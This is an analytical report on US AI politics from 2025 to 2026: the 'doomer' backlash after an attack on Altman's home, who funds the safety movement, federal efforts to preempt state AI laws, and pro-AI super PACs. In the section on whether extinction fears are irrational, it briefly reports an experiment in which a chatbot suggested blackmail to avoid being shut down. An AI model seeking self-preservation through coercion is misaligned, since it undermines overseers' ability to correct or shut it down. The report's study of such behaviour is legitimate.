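On April 10, 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors said the suspect carried a document that described a plan to kill Altman and referred to humanity's "impending extinction", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026).

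Krishnan's post followed two days later. The investor Tan made the fullest case against the movement in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, calling the attack the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology. He noted that the suspect had held six community roles on the online server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development. He also quoted the protest group Stop AI, which had accused OpenAI of "attempted murder of everyone". Andreessen had made much the same charge against people who would slow AI down.

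Some safety advocates took seriously the argument that apocalyptic language can encourage violence. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, condemned the attack and said the whole community was not to blame. But he accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, and said that preventing radicalization had to be a constant effort. The Decoder reported that a PauseAI moderator had warned the suspect that calls for violence would lead to a ban, but Tan says PauseAI moderators had deleted another member's warning about violent rhetoric.

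Krishnan's accusation also applies to parts of the industry, since Altman and other executives have warned of mass destruction. Lehane acknowledged some of this. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he criticized both the doomers and people who promise a life of leisure. Wright suggested another possible cause of the attack, the belief that rich people were blocking any regulation through normal politics. One man's alleged crime isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

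### The September 2026 campaign

The labels spread furthest after September 8, when an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a widely read warning about AI. Within days, the Defense Department had posted about effective altruism, and Under Secretary Emil Michael had told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. The administration argued that such views would put the United States at risk of falling behind China. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described officials as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

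*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", and another tied AI safety to the "woke left". All nine spiked after the resignation. Many of the most active accounts belonged to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and other groups with links to the industry. But commentators with no known ties to it also posted heavily, including some on the left who regard the safety fears as industry hype.

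Johnston is a critic of the backlash, and he chose both the keywords and the accounts, so his data can't show what share of all criticism came from the industry. Simultaneous posts are also weak evidence of coordination, because a resignation that drew 173 million views would have provoked many people to post independently.

Johnston thinks the attacks are working in many ways, and the White House's participation supports this. The public's response is less clear. He cites polling by Blue Rose Research which suggested that AI's importance to people had risen more in one week than in the previous year, but people can pay attention to a warning without believing it. To isolate the effect of the word "doomer", researchers would need an experiment in which some people read a warning from a "doomer" and others read the same warning without the label.

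### Are the fears irrational?

Andreessen's best argument in 2023 was that the fear of extinction was unscientific. He asked what the testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it. He also argued that AI has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole human species.

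But many people who build the technology take the danger seriously. Johnston reports that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI labs endorsed developing ways to pace frontier development, and that Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later did the same. Ignorance of the technology can't explain their concern. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that such insiders are sincere but doesn't think their sincerity is a reason to believe them. He says that almost the entire AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalists, a movement devoted to better reasoning. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

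Researchers can now test some of the narrower claims. In one Anthropic experiment, a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. This result makes the comparison with a toaster less convincing, though it is far from showing that AI will kill everyone.

The word "doomer" covers very different beliefs. Yudkowsky considers extinction the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions. Someone who puts the risk at 3 percent expects to survive but may still want mandatory safety tests, just as homeowners who don't expect a fire still buy insurance. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Pinker (2026) separates AI safety from AI doom in his critique. The charge of irrationality is much stronger against people who are nearly certain of extinction than against people who want precautions.

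### Do a few wealthy donors fund the movement?

According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks made the donor claim in November 2025, when he argued that "propaganda money" had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. His evidence came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with catastrophic AI risk. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Bankman-Fried. She put their combined giving at more than $1 billion and identified Moskovitz's organization, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), as by far the largest source.

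The claim that the money is concentrated is well supported. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade, and Tan cites a single cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute worth more than $660 million. But the $1 billion includes money for studying AI risk as well as for campaigning. Open Philanthropy has funded technical research at AI companies and reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Leading the Future, by comparison, announced $100 million at its launch for political work alone.

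Some of the safety groups do pay to influence the public. The Future of Life Institute plans to spend $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year, according to its application form for content creators. ControlAI, a British group, drew just over 8,000 views in total with the videos on its own channel in 2025 and early 2026, but 1.6 million with a single paid collaboration.

Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realize its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that the movement was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks described. Responding to the word "cult", he said he would like to see one that saved 50,000 lives a year. He also said that a risk can't be dismissed just because rich people agree it is serious.

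Concentrated funding doesn't prove that donors created the public's distrust. Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China and 39 percent in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Many differences between the two countries could explain that gap. If the donors' message had caused it, Americans should worry most about extinction. But the Seismic Foundation, which works on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction last among concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships.

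### Does the movement serve the leading companies?

Andreessen feared that regulation would create a cartel of approved AI companies, as he believed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had done with the largest banks. Pro-AI super PACs now apply this argument to Anthropic, which received early investments from Moskovitz and Tallinn. Anthropic says good governance requires more scrutiny of all AI companies, including itself.

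Huang's version is that the warnings help sell products. According to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), he told a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2026 that people were talking about AI's threat to cybersecurity because companies were about to launch products, and asked, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Writers on the left agree with part of this. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders' warnings distract from harm AI is already doing and make their work seem important enough to deserve enormous investment. Huang's theory is hard to reconcile with Sacks's, that doom talk turns the public against the industry.

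The fight over SB 1047 is evidence against the cartel theory, because OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a bill that would have spared most start-ups, and Anthropic leaned towards supporting it only after amendments. Some advocates also want an immediate halt to work on superintelligent AI, which would stop the leading companies' most ambitious projects. Still, a market leader can gain from regulation that its critics also want. Philip Morris, for example, supported the 2009 tobacco law.

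Some advocates worry about their movement's financial and personal ties to AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticized its safety practices, denied that advocates raise the alarm to help AI labs. But he saw a real risk that many of them were "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose measures that would hurt those companies much.

### Names for anti-smoking campaigners and climate scientists

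Tobacco companies' internal papers often called anti-smoking campaigners "antis", and some defenders of smoking called them "health fascists". Campaigners could easily answer the charge of fanaticism by citing measured deaths. AI safety advocates rely mostly on forecasts about systems that nobody has built yet, so the charge is harder for them to refute.

In climate politics the usual word was "alarmist", which resembles "doomer" more closely because both imply that the speaker exaggerates a future danger. The Heartland Institute, a Chicago think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, took the tactic furthest in May 2012, when it put up a digital billboard with a picture of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people with mail bombs, and a message saying he still believed in global warming. In its press release, quoted by the National Wildlife Federation (2012), Heartland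 also named Charles Manson and Fidel Castro, and suggested Osama bin Laden for later billboards.

Heartland took the billboard down after 24 hours. Its president, Joseph Bast, called it an "experiment" meant to "turn the tables" on climate advocates, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heartland Institute's digital billboards make bombastic comparisons*. Donors still ended their support. The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that an association of Bermuda insurers, which had given $125,000 over two years, was the first to withdraw, and that State Farm and the drinks company Diageo had also withdrawn.

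Estimates of Heartland's loss over the billboard vary widely. Mongabay (2012) put the early loss at $180,000, but included General Motors, which had withdrawn before the billboard went up. NRDC's *Heartland Institute releases new fake science report, shoots self in foot* cites The Economist's estimate of $825,000. Scholars and Rogues (2013), a blog critical of Heartland, counted $1.315 million in lost corporate donations, about 17 percent of what Heartland had planned to raise in 2012. Heartland had raised less the year before, $4.6 million according to figures in DeSmog's *Corporate Exodus From Heartland Institute Continues As USAA and Insurers Bail*, and the highest estimate equals 29 percent of that sum.

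Goldenberg reported in *Heartland Institute In Financial Crisis After Billboard Controversy* that Bast acknowledged the billboard had badly hurt Heartland, but also blamed his own weak financial management. Heartland was vulnerable because it relied on money from insurers and consumer brands that gained little from insulting people who accepted climate science. Leading the Future's backers include investors and executives with a direct interest in its cause, so they would probably tolerate harsher language before they withdrew their funding.

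## The drive to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

The investors and officials who attacked "doomers" also wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Congress had passed no law on the risks of frontier models, so the binding American rules came from the states. Tobacco companies, and later supporters of natural gas, had persuaded state legislatures to overrule towns. AI companies and their allies similarly asked Congress to overrule the states.

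In 2025, supporters of preemption offered no federal rules to replace the state laws. In 2026 they began to.

| Date | Proposal | State laws it would block, and for how long | Federal rules in exchange | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | Almost all regulation of AI, for ten years | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Autumn 2025 | Addition to the defense bill | Similar, though some Republicans wanted exemptions | None | Republicans dropped it |
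| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Laws that officials consider "onerous", with no end date | None | In force, but cannot itself repeal a state law |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (House draft) | Laws on the development of AI models, for three years | Safety plans, audits, incident reports | Gave way to the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Developers' duties on three subjects related to catastrophic risk, with no end date | As above, plus emergency orders | Trahan is revising it |
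| September 2026 | Senate draft | State AI laws, exact scope not public | Duty of care, power to block models | No published text as of mid-September |
| November 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act | Only laws that protect less than the federal rule | Stronger oversight of the largest developers | Planned for the new Congress |

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added the moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's main tax and spending package. The moratorium would have stopped states and towns from enforcing almost any law that specifically regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. This included laws on subjects such as hiring software and chatbots, as well as catastrophic risk. States and towns could still have enforced general laws that treated AI like any other technology.

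The House passed the package by one vote. Senate Republicans were using a procedure that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money.

Andreessen Horowitz and several of the largest technology companies supported a moratorium. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed it as too blunt. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors also opposed it, many of whom cared more about states' rights than about AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had protected musicians against AI imitations of their voices, briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions. She then abandoned the deal and proposed deleting the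 moratorium, which the Senate did on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of preemption voted to delete the provision once they had lost. But the vote also shows how hard it was to defend blocking state AI laws while Congress did nothing itself. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, wrote in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that the moratorium would have erased California's and New York's frontier AI laws before they took effect.

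### The defense bill and the executive order

That autumn, Republican leaders, with Trump's public support, tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress can hardly refuse to pass. Trahan describes the proposal as the same ban, but its final terms were never settled in public. Some Republicans wanted a compromise that would let states protect children and prevent fraud, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The leaders gave up in early December after meeting much the same resistance from state officials and members of both parties as in the summer.

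Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state's law, so this one relied on lawsuits and withholding money. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), it directed the attorney general to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws were considered "onerous" would also lose access to the money in a federal broadband program that was not meant for building networks.

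The order also called for draft legislation to preempt state laws that conflicted with its policy, except those on child safety, as EducationCounsel's *E-Update for December 22, 2025* (2025) explains. The White House published its recommendations in March 2026 and asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comments on a policy statement that federal law could implicitly preempt laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC had no power to preempt state law. A policy statement can give the agency's view, but courts decide whether a federal statute overrides a state one.

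Colorado may be the order's clearest success. Its 2024 law required developers and users of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending to guard against discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relied mainly on notices to the public. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

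The lawsuits probably added to the pressure on Colorado's legislators, but they don't fully explain the retreat. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law, and the state had postponed it before Trump issued the order.

The threat to funding also didn't stop other states from regulating AI. California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, and Illinois later enacted the first American law to require annual independent safety audits of frontier developers. A legislature may still have quietly dropped a bill for fear of losing funding, which would be much harder to detect than a lawsuit.

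### Federal duties in exchange for preemption

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan proposed a trade. Their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Two other Republicans and two other Democrats released it with them. In a joint article, Obernolte and Trahan argued for greater uniformity and said lasting policy needed support from both parties, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

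In return, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and submit to independent audits. Violations would have carried penalties of up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal rules. The audit requirement and the preemption clause would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

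The bargain depended on the definition of "development", which covered everything a developer did to a model before making it available, including deciding whether it was safe enough to release. States could have regulated how people used a finished model, but they could not have set their own safety tests for its release. The clause also applied to any AI model, while the main federal duties applied only to frontier developers, so a company building a smaller model would have escaped both state rules on development and those federal duties.

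Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office listed the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the draft would "federalize". The draft would also have preempted a California requirement to publish summaries of training data. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which seeks AI safeguards, called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the focus on catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

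The legal researcher Charlie Bullock gave a more mixed verdict in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He considered the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the draft as a whole would do more harm than good. He also pointed out that the debate had shifted a long way since April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Trump administration officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI began to take them seriously. That helps explain why preemption now came with safety rules, as do the earlier defeats, which had shown that preemption could not pass alone.

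Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in July. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would preserve general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, and laws that protect children. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the existing California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets, despite the word "new" in the bill.

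The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Violations could cost $10 million a day. But the bill would forbid any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on those grounds by other means.

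The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's Best* welcomed the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that preemption would begin at once and never expire, while the market for independent safety assessors would take years to develop. The bill's timetable supports the first part of this objection. The largest developers would have up to a year to hire an assessor after the government licensed the first suitable one, and states could not impose their own audits in the meantime. Some federal duties, such as reporting serious incidents, would apply to developers sooner.

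By September 17, eleven AI bills had left committee but none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

### The Senate draft and the position after the election

Senate negotiators considered a bill that would override state AI laws in exchange for stricter federal rules. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarized a Reuters report on the talks among Cruz, the Republican majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

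Two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks described these terms, but the negotiators had published no text. They still disagreed about who would run the safety tests and how much power the government should have. Even as a draft, the proposal shows how much more the industry was being asked to accept in exchange for preemption. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed California's SB 1047, which contained a similar duty.

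Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate in November 2026. On November 19, Trahan published plans for a revised FRONTIER Act with what she called "floor preemption", meaning that the federal rule would override only state laws that were less protective. The revised bill would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, require developers to report near misses as well as serious incidents, and let the government order a developer that failed to control catastrophic risk to fix or pause a model.

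A floor would be harder to apply than it sounds. One law might demand an incident report within a day, while another allows three days but requires a much fuller report. Either could be called more protective, and Congress would have to say whether a court, a federal agency or the state itself should decide which one is. Broadband Breakfast raised this question ahead of a discussion of the bill in December.

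In early December 2026, no federal statute broadly preempted state AI laws. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January, but Trump could still veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats can block a federal limit on state regulation, but they will probably need Trump's agreement to enact national minimum standards. If the two sides fail to agree, the state laws will remain, so delay doesn't spare AI companies from regulation as it did tobacco companies when the McCain bill died in 1998. The administration can, however, continue to challenge the state laws in court.

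A compromise on narrow preemption remains possible. Americans for Responsible Innovation has conditionally accepted narrow preemption in principle, as part of a federal system with safety checks. It wants the government to provide those checks until there are enough qualified private assessors. Its dispute with the bill's sponsors is therefore partly about what states should get in exchange and when, and partly about whether Congress should preempt them at all.

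### The case for one national rule

A frontier model is expensive to train and usually goes on sale across the country at once. If New York requires a change to how a model is trained, the developer can't easily train a separate version for Ohio. The strictest state may therefore set the rule for everyone, although people elsewhere never voted for its legislature. A local smoking ban doesn't have this effect, because a restaurant in the next town can follow its own town's rules.

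Conflicting duties would make the problem worse. One state might require a company to publish test results that another wanted kept secret for security, or require a safeguard that another considered censorship. Even laws that agree in substance may use different definitions, forms and deadlines. A company's safety staff would then have to prove compliance several times over, leaving them less time to examine the model.

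These costs are hardest on small firms. A company with ten employees may need almost as much legal advice to understand a new law as a company with ten thousand. Large developers can spread that cost over billions of dollars in revenue, so fifty sets of rules could protect the companies that safety advocates most want to restrain from smaller competitors.

Congress also has the constitutional power to regulate interstate commerce, and the federal government knows far more than a state about biological weapons, foreign cyberattacks and military uses of AI. An accident with a model released in Texas could harm people in every other state. Trahan's office made a version of this argument for the June draft, saying that frontier safety standards "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level". Supporters add that excessive regulation could make the United States lose its lead over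 China.

This is a strong case for a good federal law but a much weaker one for the 2025 moratorium, which would have removed state rules without putting any federal safety duty on frontier developers. National uniformity would have meant leaving the same dangerous conduct unregulated in every state.

### How much the state laws conflict

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is the main test. Large developers must publish a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The subjects it must cover include cybersecurity for unreleased models and incident response, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days.

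The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it that December only with amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. Like SB 53, the final law relies on published safety plans and incident reports, but it gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

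A developer can satisfy both the California and New York reporting deadlines by meeting New York's. The two laws may require duplicate paperwork, but they don't force a company to choose which one to obey. Carnegie had earlier found that the California and New York measures and a Michigan bill all required large developers to publish safety and security protocols. The June 2026 federal draft then used SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers and very similar figures for deaths and damage. That much borrowing from state law suggests that the states had not left companies with an unworkable mix of rules.

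Illinois's requirement for annual audits is a real difference, but a company can meet it without breaking California's or New York's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists independent verification among the main requirements of the June draft too, along with transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

The concern about small firms is a weak objection to these laws. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue, and the final RAISE Act covers similarly large companies. Neither law is aimed mainly at start-ups that build products on someone else's model.

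The argument is stronger against laws on how businesses use AI, such as Colorado's original act. Many more companies use AI to screen job applicants than train frontier models, and some operate in several states. But both of Obernolte and Trahan's 2026 texts would have preempted the frontier laws, where the evidence of conflict was weakest. They would have left states free to regulate business uses of AI, although small firms were more likely to encounter those laws.

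Congress can regulate interstate commerce, but a state law isn't unconstitutional just because it has effects in other states. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's housing standards for pigs whose pork is sold in the state, although most of the farmers affected worked elsewhere. The decision does not guarantee that a state AI law would survive a constitutional challenge, but companies still need Congress if they want a secure national rule.

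The patchwork argument is stronger as a prediction than as a description of the frontier laws in 2026. The White House counted more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures when Trump signed the executive order. Most state bills never become law, and many of these did not concern frontier safety. Still, Trahan writes that legislators across the country are asking "how far they can go", and agreement among three states doesn't guarantee that thirty would agree.

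Trahan also argues that California has disproved the claim about China, because SB 53 has been in force since January and many leading AI companies remain in the state. This is useful evidence against the fear that any state safety law would drive them out. But the law mostly requires planning and disclosure, and a state ban on releasing certain models might have very different results. One year is also too short to judge the law's effect on innovation.

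### Snow's comparison with tobacco

In *Big Tech is Trying to Burn Privacy to the Ground* (2024), Jake Snow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California, compared technology companies' campaign against state privacy laws with tobacco companies' campaign against smoking bans. In Snow's account, the industry first promotes weak laws in friendly states, then complains about the resulting patchwork of state laws, and finally asks a higher level of government to preempt the stronger ones.

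The second step matches closely. Tobacco companies promoted articles against a "patchwork of local laws" and paid for research on what such laws would cost restaurant chains. Technology trade groups used the word "patchwork" four times in five paragraphs of a 2024 letter to Congress about privacy. Supporters of AI preemption make the same complaint. The shared vocabulary proves little by itself, because a company with a real compliance problem would probably choose the same word.

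The third step works the same way in AI as it did in tobacco. Victor Crawford, a former Tobacco Institute lobbyist, said in 1995 that the industry's "first priority has always been to preempt the field", at the federal level if possible. The 2025 moratorium would have moved the decision from state legislatures, where safety advocates were winning, to a Congress that had enacted no comparable rules. The moratorium went further than most tobacco preemption bills, which at least included a weak statewide restriction on smoking.

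The first step doesn't describe frontier AI well. Snow pointed to a Virginia privacy law that began as text from an Amazon lobbyist, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act were narrower versions of proposals by legislators who wanted regulation. AI companies also don't all want the same thing from Congress, as Amodei's opposition to the moratorium showed.

The federal duties offered in 2026 also weaken the comparison. Snow likened weak privacy laws to non-smoking sections, which looked like protection but let smoke drift in. But independent audits and a power to suspend a dangerous model could protect people better than some of the state laws they would replace. That would depend on the final text and on whether officials were willing to use their powers, so the timing and permanence of preemption matter.

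The biggest difference is that restaurant smoking bans had mostly local effects, while rules on training an AI model affect customers throughout the country. A town's ban didn't change the cigarettes on sale anywhere else, and most of the benefit went to people who worked or ate in its restaurants. The dangers that training rules are meant to prevent also affect people throughout the country, so states with no AI companies of their own have an interest in the outcome.

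The 2009 tobacco law is a closer precedent for the 2026 House bills. It preempted state standards for cigarettes but not state smoking bans, and the bills similarly separated how a model is made from how it is used. Snow's comparison works better for state laws on use, because a state can govern how its own schools, landlords and employers use AI without deciding how a company in another state must train it.

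## Pro-AI super PACs from their launch to the primaries, August 2025 to June 2026

In August 2025, less than two months after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws, a group of technology investors and executives announced Leading the Future, a fund of more than $100 million for the 2026 elections. One of its backers, Andreessen Horowitz, had supported the moratorium. The fund would try to influence who sat in Congress, using a method the cryptocurrency industry had tried a year earlier.

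### The method that Fairshake used in 2024

Fairshake is a trio of super PACs that supports crypto-friendly candidates from both parties. According to an article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office, it spent $200 million on the 2024 elections, enough to overwhelm most individual candidates. Mueller (2025), in *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*, reported that about $40 million went to help Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, defeat Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. About $20 million more helped Democratic Senate candidates in Arizona and Michigan.

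Fairshake put pressure on politicians instead of trying to win voters over to crypto. A former employee of the crypto exchange Coinbase, quoted in Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024), said it had almost no interest in explaining how the technology worked and aimed at "hitting politicians where they are most sensitive", meaning their re-election. Advertisements on other subjects could threaten their re-election just as well.

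The last part of the method was to make an example of a candidate. Fairshake spent about $10 million against Representative Katie Porter in California's Democratic Senate primary. She favored strict financial regulation but had taken no real position on crypto. A crypto advocate told Mueller that Fairshake chose its races to build a "mystique", so that politicians would never dare to oppose it.

Fairshake may have gained some of that mystique by choosing races it was likely to win. Mueller found that 61 of the 65 congressional races Fairshake entered also drew money from the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), its staff or its super PAC. Two people with knowledge of Fairshake's deliberations said it had followed AIPAC's lead, and one said it wanted headlines from likely wins. Fairshake denied this and said it judged candidates only on crypto policy. AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates,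 so some overlap was inevitable. Several of Fairshake's allies joined the committees that drafted a 2025 law on stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to hold a steady value.

### Leading the Future

Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, had advised Fairshake, according to NOTUS. He had also worked for prominent New York Democrats, while the other leader, Zac Moffatt, founded a consulting firm that serves Republicans. In their launch statement, reproduced in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), they described a bipartisan "political and policy center of gravity for the AI industry". They argued that AI already helped people work more efficiently and attracted hundreds of billions of dollars in investment a year. They said they would oppose policies that threatened these benefits by "unduly constraining or delaying AI development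 in the United States".

The leaders say they support regulation, as long as Congress writes it. They promise to back candidates who want a "national regulatory framework for AI", which NOTUS (2026) calls a euphemism for blocking state laws. That description fits the 2025 moratorium better than the later federal bills, which would have put safety duties on developers.

The network has one super PAC for Democratic races, Think Big, and another for Republican ones, American Mission. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, runs advertisements about policy and does not have to name its donors. NOTUS explains that such a nonprofit can even criticize a named candidate's record on AI. If it avoids phrases such as "vote against", it has to report only its total fundraising, once a year. In November 2025, while Republican leaders were trying to add preemption to the defense bill, the network began a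 $10 million campaign for a national policy that would override state laws, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025).

Very few people supplied the disclosed money. Leading the Future's main super PAC raised $50.3 million in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife, Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each. Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm provided all of the $25 million that it raised in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Ron Conway, also an investor, gave Think Big $500,000, and a company belonging to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, gave American Mission $250,000. David Sacks's complaint that a few rich donors finance the safety movement therefore applies to its opponents too.

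News reports often call this OpenAI's super PAC, although they name Brockman, not the company, as the donor. But Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* describes the fund as at least partly the idea of OpenAI's Chris Lehane.

The network's own fundraising totals are much higher than those in its main super PAC's filings. It said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and more than $140 million by the spring of 2026. Money given to the nonprofit could account for part of the difference, but outsiders can't check this.

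A second pro-industry fund, Innovation Council Action, had Sacks's backing and promised $100 million for candidates who supported President Trump's AI agenda. In *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*, Transformer found no record that the fund had spent anything on elections.

### Meta's state committees

Meta set up its own operation aimed at the states. It spent more than $1.2 million on Texas's primaries for state offices, including the legislature, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) reports that Meta also funded a super PAC in California and, with Google, a second one focused on California legislative races. The Information reported that Meta was spending, or planned to spend, tens of millions of dollars on legislative races in Texas and Illinois.

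A company can have reasons besides frontier safety laws to care about state legislators. Meta has data center campuses in Texas, where the leaders of both chambers have made data centers a priority for 2027. Meta's political committees may therefore have had as much to do with water, land and electricity as with the risks of AI models.

### Public First and the conditions on Anthropic's gifts

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. They gave Public First nearly the same structure as Leading the Future.

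| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan super PAC | Leading the Future | Public First PAC |
| Super PAC for Democratic races | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Super PAC for Republican races | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Nonprofit with undisclosed donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Total it says it has raised | More than $140 million (spring 2026) | More than $80 million (June 2026) |
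| Position on state AI laws | One national framework should replace them | Congress should not override them without stronger federal safeguards |

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action. It said that "vast resources" had gone to organizations opposed to AI safeguards and that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". Journalists assumed the money would pay for election advertisements. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected them until April, when Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections — despite what everyone thought* asked whether the gift complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors. Anthropic then disclosed that it had barred the use of its money to influence federal elections.

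Transformer argued that Public First had benefited because politicians and other donors mistakenly thought a very rich company was behind its campaigns. In July, Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and said openly that neither gift could be used to support or oppose a candidate at any level of government.

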